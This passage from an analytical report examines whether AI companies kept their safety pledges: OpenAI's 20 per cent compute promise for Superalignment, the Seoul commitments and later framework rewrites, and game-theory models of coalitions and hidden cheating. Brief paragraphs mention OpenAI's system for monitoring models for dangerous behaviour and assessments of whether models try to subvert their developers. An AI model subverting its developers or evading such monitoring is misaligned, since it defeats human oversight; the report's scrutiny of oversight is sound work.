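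The sources stayed anonymous because some feared for their jobs and some for their shares in the company, since OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell how many of the six had seen the compute budget and how many had heard about it from colleagues. Five said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the rest of the board's majority to dismiss Altman, who then returned. But another said that the team had struggled for compute from the beginning, in which case Sutskever's loss of influence cannot be the whole explanation.

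In a second account, published in 2026, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation and reported that the team got only around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. If these are shares of all the computing power OpenAI had at the time, they are low even for the "5% a year" reading. Five per cent of OpenAI's 2023 computing power would equal 2 per cent of the total only if the total had already grown two and a half times.

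The team did get some compute for its work, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. If the anonymous accounts are right, the team received only part of the compute it was promised. They do not prove that OpenAI broke the promise as written, because the four years run until July 2027 and the text set no minimum for the early years.

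### How OpenAI restated the promise

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded to Leike on X. They thanked Leike and argued for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, with more weight on models under development than on theories about future ones. That is a defensible approach to safety research and might justify moving people and chips, but neither man mentions the 20 per cent in the passages Kahn quotes.

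On 22 July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to devote "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was actually using for that research. Even the senators, who were checking the promise, left out the words "secured to date", which defined the computing power that the 20 percent referred to.

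BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. Altman wrote on X on 1 August, in a post reproduced by NDTV, that the company was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July.

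He was partly right. The 2023 post did expect many teams to contribute, so OpenAI had some basis for denying that it owed all of the promised compute to the Superalignment team. It had much less basis for replacing "superintelligence alignment" with "safety efforts", which weakened the promise even though OpenAI presented it as a restatement. In 2023 OpenAI had described the new team's work as "in addition to" its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation. On Altman's wording, compute for those existing efforts could also count towards the fifth, including work OpenAI was doing before it made the promise.

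### What OpenAI has disclosed since

In August 2026, after pausing some of its training, OpenAI introduced a system that monitors its most capable models for dangerous behaviour while they work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this takes computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent "of the inference compute being monitored", meaning the compute used to run models, as opposed to training them. This is a different measure from the fifth of its computing power that OpenAI promised for alignment research. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not intend to pass the cost on to customers.

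This monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour, whereas the 2023 promise was for research into building models that don't misbehave. The 20 per cent also applies only to the compute being monitored, so if a laboratory has 100 units of compute and monitors 30 of them, the monitoring uses six. The two commitments are easy to confuse: Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* has a headline suggesting that AI companies now devote 20 per cent of their resources to alignment, although its text explains that OpenAI claimed no such thing.

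In the same post, OpenAI said it was continuing "to invest aggressively" in alignment research, and Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, wrote in the essay *An Alien Mind* that "we invest heavily". Neither gave an amount. OpenAI gave a more concrete sign of priority when it moved its work to more secure systems that summer and said it was moving safety and alignment workloads first.

OpenAI clearly keeps records from which it could calculate the share of its computing power that goes to alignment research. In September 2026 it published figures on how it had reallocated its chips after restricting work on Astra, its newest class of models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026), the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in a week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent,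 offsetting about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis. Publishing the percentage for alignment research as well would reveal little more to competitors.

Deciding what belongs in that percentage would be harder. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment has been "very intertwined" with general progress in AI. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI regards this technique as alignment work, but it was also key to making AI assistants useful. A company that wanted a high figure could count a great deal of ordinary product training, so any published share would need a definition of what it includes.

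Grants are easier to trace than computing power. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, pledged to make $1 billion of grants over the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). That pledge has an amount and a deadline, and the foundation's tax filings should eventually show whether it paid. But the grants are for purposes such as health research and easing AI's effects on jobs, and they don't replace the computing power promised for alignment research.

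Outsiders may learn more about the quality of OpenAI's alignment work than about its quantity. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that give assessors access to source code, training data and researchers, among other things. Apollo will test four claims, all about whether models try to subvert their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. None concerns how much compute the company devotes to alignment.

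### Competing for chips every quarter

After a chief executive promises a team a fifth of the company's compute, someone still has to set it aside from the normal budget. According to Kahn's sources, nobody at OpenAI did, so the Superalignment team had to argue for its share along with everyone else.

At one of those quarterly reviews, a product group might request a thousand chips for a feature that launches next month and whose revenue it can forecast. The alignment team might request the same chips for experiments that may pay off in several years, and rivals would benefit too because OpenAI has said it will share the results broadly. These differences favor the product group, and executives could give it the chips without feeling that they had broken a promise, because the promise runs for four years and the researchers could catch up later. Executives could use the same reasoning at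 every one of the sixteen reviews in those four years except the last.

Competition between companies makes it more tempting to refuse alignment researchers computing power. OpenAI's promise did not depend on what Google or Anthropic did, but a product group can always point out that a rival is about to launch something similar. The pressures between laboratories that Askell and colleagues described therefore affect even a promise that only one laboratory made.

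Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of Superalignment with enough political capital to win arguments over compute, and that he played no part in directing the team after November 2023. A commitment that depends on one executive's standing can lapse when he falls out with the chief executive, even if nobody changes its wording.

Some of the shortfall may have a more innocent explanation. A team of about 25 might not have been able to use a fifth of OpenAI's compute, even though its refused requests show that it wanted more than it got. OpenAI's leaders may also have decided that the money was better spent on testing current models. Either would have been a reason to revise the promise openly and explain why.

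A stronger promise would have specified an amount of compute, a minimum for each year and the kind of work that counted, and would have committed OpenAI to publish how much it used. It would also have required more compute. In the invented example, a fifth of all the laboratory's compute comes to 540 units in the fourth year, more than five times what the laboratory had when it made the promise, and few companies would agree to that in advance. OpenAI chose a fixed base and a long deadline, and it did not promise in its 2023 post to report how much compute it had used when the four years end in July 2027.

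## The 2024 Seoul commitments: one template, twenty companies, uneven results

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to a common text, whereas OpenAI had worded its computing promise alone. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. Several groups have since counted and graded the results.

### What the companies agreed to write

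The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the Seoul summit, announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. Most of the leading American developers signed. So did Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China), according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

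The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents. Its central promises are that each company will:

1. set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them, explain how it chose those thresholds, and give specific examples;
2. assess whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is;
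3. explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds;
4. in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep them there.

Each company could choose its own kind of threshold. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. A risk threshold sets a limit on how likely or how large a harm may be. Testing for a capability is more reliable than estimating a probability, but the probability is closer to what the public wants to know. The signatories accepted that, for either kind, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

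Other parts of the text gave companies more discretion. Companies would consult their home governments on thresholds "as appropriate". They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They could also change their approach as the science developed, if they publicly explained why. The text did not specify who would judge whether a framework was good enough.

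The signatories also reaffirmed the practices in the White House commitments, from red-teaming to watermarking. Nine of the sixteen had already signed those commitments, so for them the main additions were the framework and the promise to hold back a model that was too dangerous. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the new commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed them but said regulation would have to accompany them.

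### Who published a framework, and when

Four more companies joined before the deadline: the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax, and the American companies Magic and Nvidia. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records one update to the list, on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025) reported that day that the number of Chinese signatories had grown.

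METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, keeps an index of the documents. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed the following.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

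IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without setting out how it would manage severe risks. Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

An earlier copy of the METR index, from about March 2025, lists ten finished frameworks and a draft from xAI. Two companies finished late. xAI published its final text in August 2025, and Nvidia published its framework sometime between March and December.

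The deadline probably made a difference. Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted their policies in 2023, before the Seoul commitments. But *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) reports that METR's first review of such policies, in August 2024, covered only three. About seven months later, there were ten finished frameworks. That increase is better evidence than any of the White House scores that a pledge changed what companies published.

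Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not fully kept the promise. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B minus, for Anthropic. The group's press release does not list the six, but METR's index lists exactly six original signatories without a framework for severe risks. If these are the companies that received an F, the other four had published something incomplete. Those four would include Meta and xAI, which the Midas Project criticised by name.

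Seoul signatories that had also signed the 2023 White House commitments were more likely to publish a safety framework. Eight of those ten companies had done so by December 2025, compared with four of the other ten. None of the three Chinese signatories had. The sample is too small to establish why the groups differ. All ten companies in the first group are North American, so they may have faced more scrutiny from the American and British groups that keep lists of published frameworks.

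The Paris summit's programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes how the French hosts had moved the focus from safety to adopting AI. With little follow-up from governments, private organisations were left to do most of the public checking.

### What the frameworks contain

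METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve published frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
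| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all nine elements. They are also the only companies that combine capability thresholds with conditions for halting both development and deployment, which were central to the Seoul text. By that measure, six of the twenty signatories had written down the core of what they promised by the end of 2025.

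Cohere's framework has neither thresholds nor conditions for halting. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code. Cohere says it left out dangers such as self-replication because the research on them is still immature. That may be a fair view of the research, but Cohere had promised to set thresholds for severe risks.

METR recorded only whether an element was present. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, graded how specific and binding the wording was. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, giving lower marks to "may" than to "will".

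Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. G42 scored 24, Meta 21 and Google 20, while Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. G42's third place warrants caution because SaferAI had helped write its framework. The scores are low partly because the benchmark draws on nuclear power and aviation, which had decades to develop their methods.

The thresholds were among the weakest parts. Companies often refer to "meaningful uplift", the extra help a model would give an attacker, without defining how much help is meaningful. Eight of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does have one such threshold, which treats self-improvement as critical if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI defines severe harm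 as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but neither it nor any other company gives the probability of such harm that it would accept.

The Seoul text also asked companies to explain how they had decided on their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that OpenAI had not done so. Google referred to "ongoing analysis" without giving details.

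Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50 per cent on the promise to stop, and eight got 25 per cent or less. OpenAI, for example, commits to halting development when a model reaches a critical threshold, but does not address withdrawing a model it has already released. Its leadership also makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. To prove that OpenAI had broken this promise, an outsider would have to show that its executives had judged the risk wrongly.

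Like the White House scores, these grades reflect what companies published, which may differ from what they did. The ranking also depends on the evidence used. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that considers other safety practices too, gave Google 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

### xAI's draft, missed date and final text

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. Three days after that date, Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported that the company had missed it, as the Midas Project had noticed.

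In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that reports a model's tests and limitations. It finished the framework in August. Stelling and colleagues note that the final version left out the draft's specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4's performance on cyberattack tests exceeded those thresholds. The timing looks bad, but it does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

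xAI made other commitments optional. In February it committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but in August it wrote only that it "may" give vetted red teams unredacted versions of its publications. Its promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances became "we may notify".

METR quotes numerical limits from xAI's final text. To release a model, xAI requires it to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This rule seems to contradict the finding by Stelling and colleagues that no company set a measurable threshold for its safeguards, unless they classified the rule as something else. xAI also requires a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure. Both rules measure a model's behaviour, whereas the thresholds that xAI removed measured its capabilities.

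xAI's draft only partly met the Seoul commitment by the deadline, and the final text came six months late. It is less clear that the August version weakened a commitment, because xAI could argue that the draft was not binding. That argument doesn't apply to Grok 4's missing model card, because xAI had separately agreed in Seoul to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

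Google had published a framework on time, but critics accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 without a model card. On 9 April, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) pointed to Google's Seoul pledge to "provide public transparency". Google did not answer Fortune's question about whether the British and American government institutes had evaluated the model.

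Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after first releasing the model as a "preview", according to a Fortune passage quoted in Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*. One AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". The card disclosed that the model had passed Google's "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks, as Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* reported. Passing that threshold doesn't mean the model reached the critical level, but because of the delay, people had been using the model for weeks before they could read about the warning.

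On 29 August, the activist group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Fortune). TIME reported that the letter demanded a specific timeline for future safety reports. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who signed it, warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated such commitments as optional.

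Google told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. It had earlier called the suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate". Supporters of the letter replied that, by Google's own account to TIME, the institute had no access before deployment.

Google partly delivered by publishing a short report several weeks late, but the wording of the Seoul commitments makes it hard to say whether the company also broke them. They set no date for reporting on a new model, and they ask companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". They don't define deployment either, so a company could claim that a public preview doesn't count. However, Google had agreed to explain how outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing its models, and the company took months to confirm that the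 British institute had done so.

### How companies rewrote their frameworks

Google changed its framework too. Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 and found that Google had removed details that would have helped outsiders judge it.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
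| The argument that a model is safe enough | Google "will" update it | Google "may" update it "if deemed necessary" |
| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |

Google's framework was the only one of the twelve to cover all four kinds of risk on SaferAI's list, including harmful manipulation. A company that simplifies its public text may also keep stricter rules internally. But the Seoul signatories had promised to explain publicly any changes to their approach, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes that weakened Google's and xAI's texts. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and published extensive reasons. It thereby kept the Seoul promise to explain changes, although holding back a model that was too dangerous was also one of the Seoul promises.

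By the summer of 2026, critics saw a broader retreat. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the findings of seven reviewers who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had every element in METR's December count. The institute has long campaigned for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, but anyone can check the panel's claim by comparing the old and new frameworks.

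The same index placed Mistral last and gave it a failing grade, along with xAI and DeepSeek. Mistral told Axios that the method penalised companies that release their models' weights, and that its customers could add the safety controls their situation required. This is a reasonable objection to some of the grading, but it doesn't explain why Mistral still had no framework ten months after the Seoul deadline, since Meta had also released models' weights and had published a framework.

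### The effects of a shared template

All twenty companies promised the same kind of document, so METR could list those that had not published one. This took far less interpretation than scoring the White House commitments. The comparison also brought quick criticism, which xAI faced three days after missing its own deadline.

Public criticism seems to have changed fewer companies' behaviour than the original deadline did. Between about March and December 2025, METR's count of signatories without a framework fell only from seven to six, when Nvidia published one. Nvidia may have had reasons other than criticism.

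A ready-made text also makes joining easy. Two of the four companies that joined just before the deadline, 01.AI and MiniMax, had still published nothing ten months later. The wording also spread beyond the signatories. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments with similar language on red-teaming and transparency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought this might lead to wider agreement on good practice. But DeepSeek had not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. The template has had more influence on law, since EU and California rules now refer to such frameworks.

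The Seoul text listed what a framework should cover but set few minimum standards, so a company could cover every topic and still commit to very little. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks. But Stelling and colleagues looked for specific arrangements, and gave seven companies a zero for internal audit and eight a zero for having an executive responsible for risk.

There is weaker evidence that companies copy one another's vague language. The two companies that updated their frameworks during the SaferAI assessment, Google and xAI, both replaced firm promises with discretionary ones. Several companies also measure their risks against competitors' risks, and Stelling and colleagues warn that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. Weak wording could spread this way, but none of this shows that Google or xAI copied anyone.

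Companies could copy strong commitments from one another's published frameworks. A company that adopted the best wording available on each of SaferAI's criteria would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Some of that wording comes from companies that are not leading developers, such as G42, which promises annual external audits, and Nvidia, which promises regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such promises may be easier for companies that are not at the frontier, because they face less pressure to carry them out. A leading developer that copied G42's promise would have to pay for the audits and risk an embarrassing result. It would spend nothing by changing "will" to "may" in its own framework, and would be freer to keep up with its rivals.

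## Why coalitions of rivals tend to be small or undemanding

When more than two laboratories are tempted to free ride, some can agree on a common rule while others stay outside. Decades before AI companies began signing pledges, economists studying cartels and environmental treaties tried to explain how many parties join such agreements and how much they promise.

### When a coalition is stable

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel. The members produce less to push up the price. The other firms sell at the same high price but produce as much as they like, so they earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had noticed the consequence in 1950, in a passage that d'Aspremont and colleagues quote. Someone trying to organise a merger gets "almost every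 encouragement, in fact, except participation" from the other firms.

A firm that leaves a cartel causes the price to fall, so higher profits outside the cartel do not necessarily break it up. The paper therefore calls a cartel stable if it is both internally stable, meaning that no member would earn more by leaving after allowing for the fall in price, and externally stable, meaning that no outsider would earn more by joining.

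With a finite number of identical firms, at least one stable cartel always exists. Suppose a cartel starts with one firm and adds another whenever an outsider would gain by joining. Each larger cartel is internally stable, because any member that left would lose that gain. The cartel is fully stable once no outsider wants to join or no outsiders remain.

This procedure can stop very early. In the paper's worked example, the only stable cartel has three firms, no matter how many more the industry has. Stability depends on how much one firm's departure changes the price. If each firm is so small that its departure doesn't change the price, no cartel is stable.

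Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how far countries can cooperate when no outside authority can enforce their treaty. Such a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because it is in that party's interest. The companies that signed the White House and Seoul commitments were in much the same position.

### A coalition of six laboratories

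Suppose six identical laboratories each choose how much effort, *q*, to put into safety. Everyone benefits equally from each unit of effort, perhaps because it makes an accident that would discredit the whole industry less likely. If *Q* is the total effort of all six, each laboratory receives

*Q* − *q*²/2,

where *q*²/2 is the cost of its own effort. This is a simple case of a model that FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, set out for countries sharing a natural resource, using an example of Barrett's.

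An outsider considers only its own payoff. At effort level *q*, an extra unit of effort brings it a benefit of 1 and costs it about *q*, so it stops at *q* = 1. Members choose the effort that is best for the coalition as a whole. With *k* members, an extra unit brings the coalition a benefit of *k*, so each member stops at *q* = *k*. In total, the members contribute *k*² units of effort and the outsiders contribute 6 − *k*.

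| Members | Effort per member | Total effort | Payoff per member | Payoff per outsider | Member's gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6 | – | 5.5 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 18 | 10 | 17.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 26 | 13.5 | 25.5 | −4 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | – | −7.5 |

The last column compares a member's payoff with what it would get if it left and the others carried on as a smaller coalition. If all six are members, for example, each gets 18, but one that left would get 25.5. The general formula for the gain from staying is

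−½(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3).

A member's gain from staying rather than leaving is positive in a coalition of two, zero in a coalition of three and negative in any larger coalition. FAO assumes that an indifferent party joins, so the largest stable coalition has three members.

A stable coalition of three raises the combined payoff of all six laboratories from 33 to 57. Full cooperation would raise it to 108, so the coalition achieves about a third of the possible gain. This share falls as laboratories are added, because the stable coalition still has only three members. In FAO's example with ten countries, the share is about 12 per cent.

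### Why the third member stays

If one of three members leaves, the other two find it worthwhile to do only 2 units of effort each instead of 3, and the leaver cuts its own effort from 3 to 1. Total effort falls by 4, which reduces the leaver's benefit by 4. The cost of its own effort also falls by 4, from 4.5 to 0.5, so it gains nothing by leaving.

When one of six members leaves, the other five each cut their effort from 6 to 5, and the leaver cuts its own from 6 to 1. This time total effort falls by 10, but the leaver saves 17.5, because its costs fall from 18 to 0.5. Each member of a larger coalition does more, so it saves more by leaving. The remaining members also cut their combined effort by more, but not by enough to offset that saving.

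When a member leaves, the others do less because their effort now benefits one member fewer, not to punish the leaver. This makes their response credible. A threat to respond more harshly might hold a larger coalition together, but only if the members would be willing to carry it out.

The result also depends on how far ahead laboratories look. The calculation assumes that a laboratory leaving the coalition expects no others to follow. Suppose instead that each laboratory can foresee further departures. A coalition of four would lose a member and shrink to three. A member of a coalition of five would therefore stay, because its departure would eventually reduce the coalition to three and leave it with 11.5 as an outsider, less than the 13.5 it has now. A coalition of six would lose a member, because the leaver could count on the other five to continue. With this much foresight, five of the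 six laboratories can cooperate with the same payoffs.

### A rule that everyone must join

One way to deter leavers is to agree that the pledge lapses unless all six laboratories take part. A laboratory that leaves then gets 5.5 instead of 25.5, which is less than the 18 it gets by staying.

If one laboratory leaves anyway, the other five would get 5.5 each by letting the pledge lapse, but 13.5 each by carrying on without the leaver. They would therefore do better to ignore their own rule, and a laboratory that expects this will leave and get 25.5.

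Many treaties have a minimum participation clause, under which the obligations bind nobody until enough countries have ratified. *International Climate Change Agreements*, part of an assessment by the UN's climate science panel (IPCC), explains that such a clause could in principle sustain full cooperation, but that the threat to drop the obligations if too few countries take part is usually not credible. Treaties also tend to end up with more members than the minimum, so one country can leave without triggering the clause. The IPCC therefore thinks these clauses may do more to coordinate countries than to stop them free riding.

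A country may be willing to join as long as it does not have to go first, and a clause of this kind removes that risk. It could do the same for a laboratory that would accept stricter testing if its main rivals did too. The laboratory could sign early and would not be bound until the others had signed.

The minimum can be set below full membership. If the six laboratories set it at five and believed the threat, each of the five members would get 13.5, but only 5.5 if it left. The sixth laboratory would get 25.5 by staying outside. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, found that countries choosing their own minimum can end up with such a partial coalition. The members are better off than with no agreement, but they may resent the outsider that benefits most.

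### Cheating that rivals cannot see

A company can be openly in or out of the coalition, but it can also stay in and secretly break its promise. It gains more the longer the breach goes unnoticed.

In a simple model, two laboratories each choose in every period whether to keep a promise or cheat. Each gets *R* per period while both keep it. A laboratory that cheats gets *T* per period for the *L* periods its rival takes to notice. The rival then abandons the agreement for good, and each gets *P* per period from then on. The weight a laboratory gives to the next period compared with the present one is δ, which is between 0 and 1. It is low if the laboratory is impatient or thinks the race may soon be over.

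Keeping the promise is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating is worth *T* for *L* periods and *P* afterwards, which comes to

[*T*(1 − δ^*L*) + *P*δ^*L*]/(1 − δ).

Keeping the promise is at least as good when

δ^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ reflects only the chance that the race will continue for another period, restraint is still worthwhile when the chance of the race ending is as high as 50%.

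| Periods before detection | Lowest δ at which restraint holds | Highest chance per period that the race ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 16% |

For a laboratory with a discount factor (δ) of 0.8, keeping the promise is worth 15. Cheating is worth 9 if the rival notices after one period and 16.8 if the rival takes four. The laboratory would therefore keep a promise that others can check within one period, but break one that takes them four periods to check.

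A promise to pause training is hard for outsiders to check, so it will hold only if violations are detected much faster or companies care much more about the distant future. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analysed a similar choice for two rival states or blocs. They gave continued cooperation a value of 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. Cheating is then unattractive as long as

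(value of winning) × (chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (chance that the first to cheat wins) < 1.

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and an unrestrained race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A state would then cheat only if it thought moving first gave it at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie argue that fast detection would keep this chance closer to 50 per cent, because the other side could respond before it fell far behind. They propose building detection into AI chips. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56 per cent, and nobody knows how highly a government or a company values winning.

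Both calculations assume that the injured party abandons the agreement after it detects cheating. Doing so hurts the injured party too, so it may prefer to forgive the cheat and start again. Barrett's 1994 paper includes a repeated game that allows only punishments the parties would not want to renegotiate. He was still pessimistic about how much such agreements could achieve.

### High compliance with easy promises

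In the early 1990s, several scholars of international law found that countries generally kept their treaties with little enforcement, and that most breaches came from unclear wording or a lack of capacity. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but doubted the explanation. Countries choose which treaties to sign, and may mostly sign those they expect to be easy to keep.

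Downs and colleagues compare this to a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts. She finds that the orchestras in her district play as accurately as those elsewhere, even though their rehearsals were cut by three-quarters, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues argue that to judge a treaty, we have to know its depth, which they measure by how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it.

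In one model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut. Deeper cuts require the threat of longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

The six laboratories show the same pattern. Suppose all six join but agree on a fixed effort lower than 6, and the other five keep to that effort if one leaves.

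| Effort promised by all six | Payoff to each | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 8 |
| 6 | 18 | 12.5 |

At first, raising the promised effort brings large benefits and little temptation to leave. Going from 1 to 2 is worth 4.5 to each laboratory, and a slight loss of reputation might be enough to deter any from leaving. Going from 5 to 6 is worth only 0.5 to each, but increases the temptation to leave by 4.5. Companies that can impose only weak penalties on one another would therefore be sensible to choose a modest promise. They would then have a good record of keeping it, but no one could infer from that record how they would behave under a stricter one.

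Downs and colleagues found several arms agreements that fit their argument. SALT I, a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and Japan often broke the rules in secret. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to some that it knew of or suspected.

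Some evidence is less favourable to the argument made by Downs and colleagues. Treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces with little provision for enforcement. They reply that the collapsing Soviet Union might have cut its forces anyway. They may be right, but their reply is hard to disprove because nobody can observe what a country would have done without a treaty.

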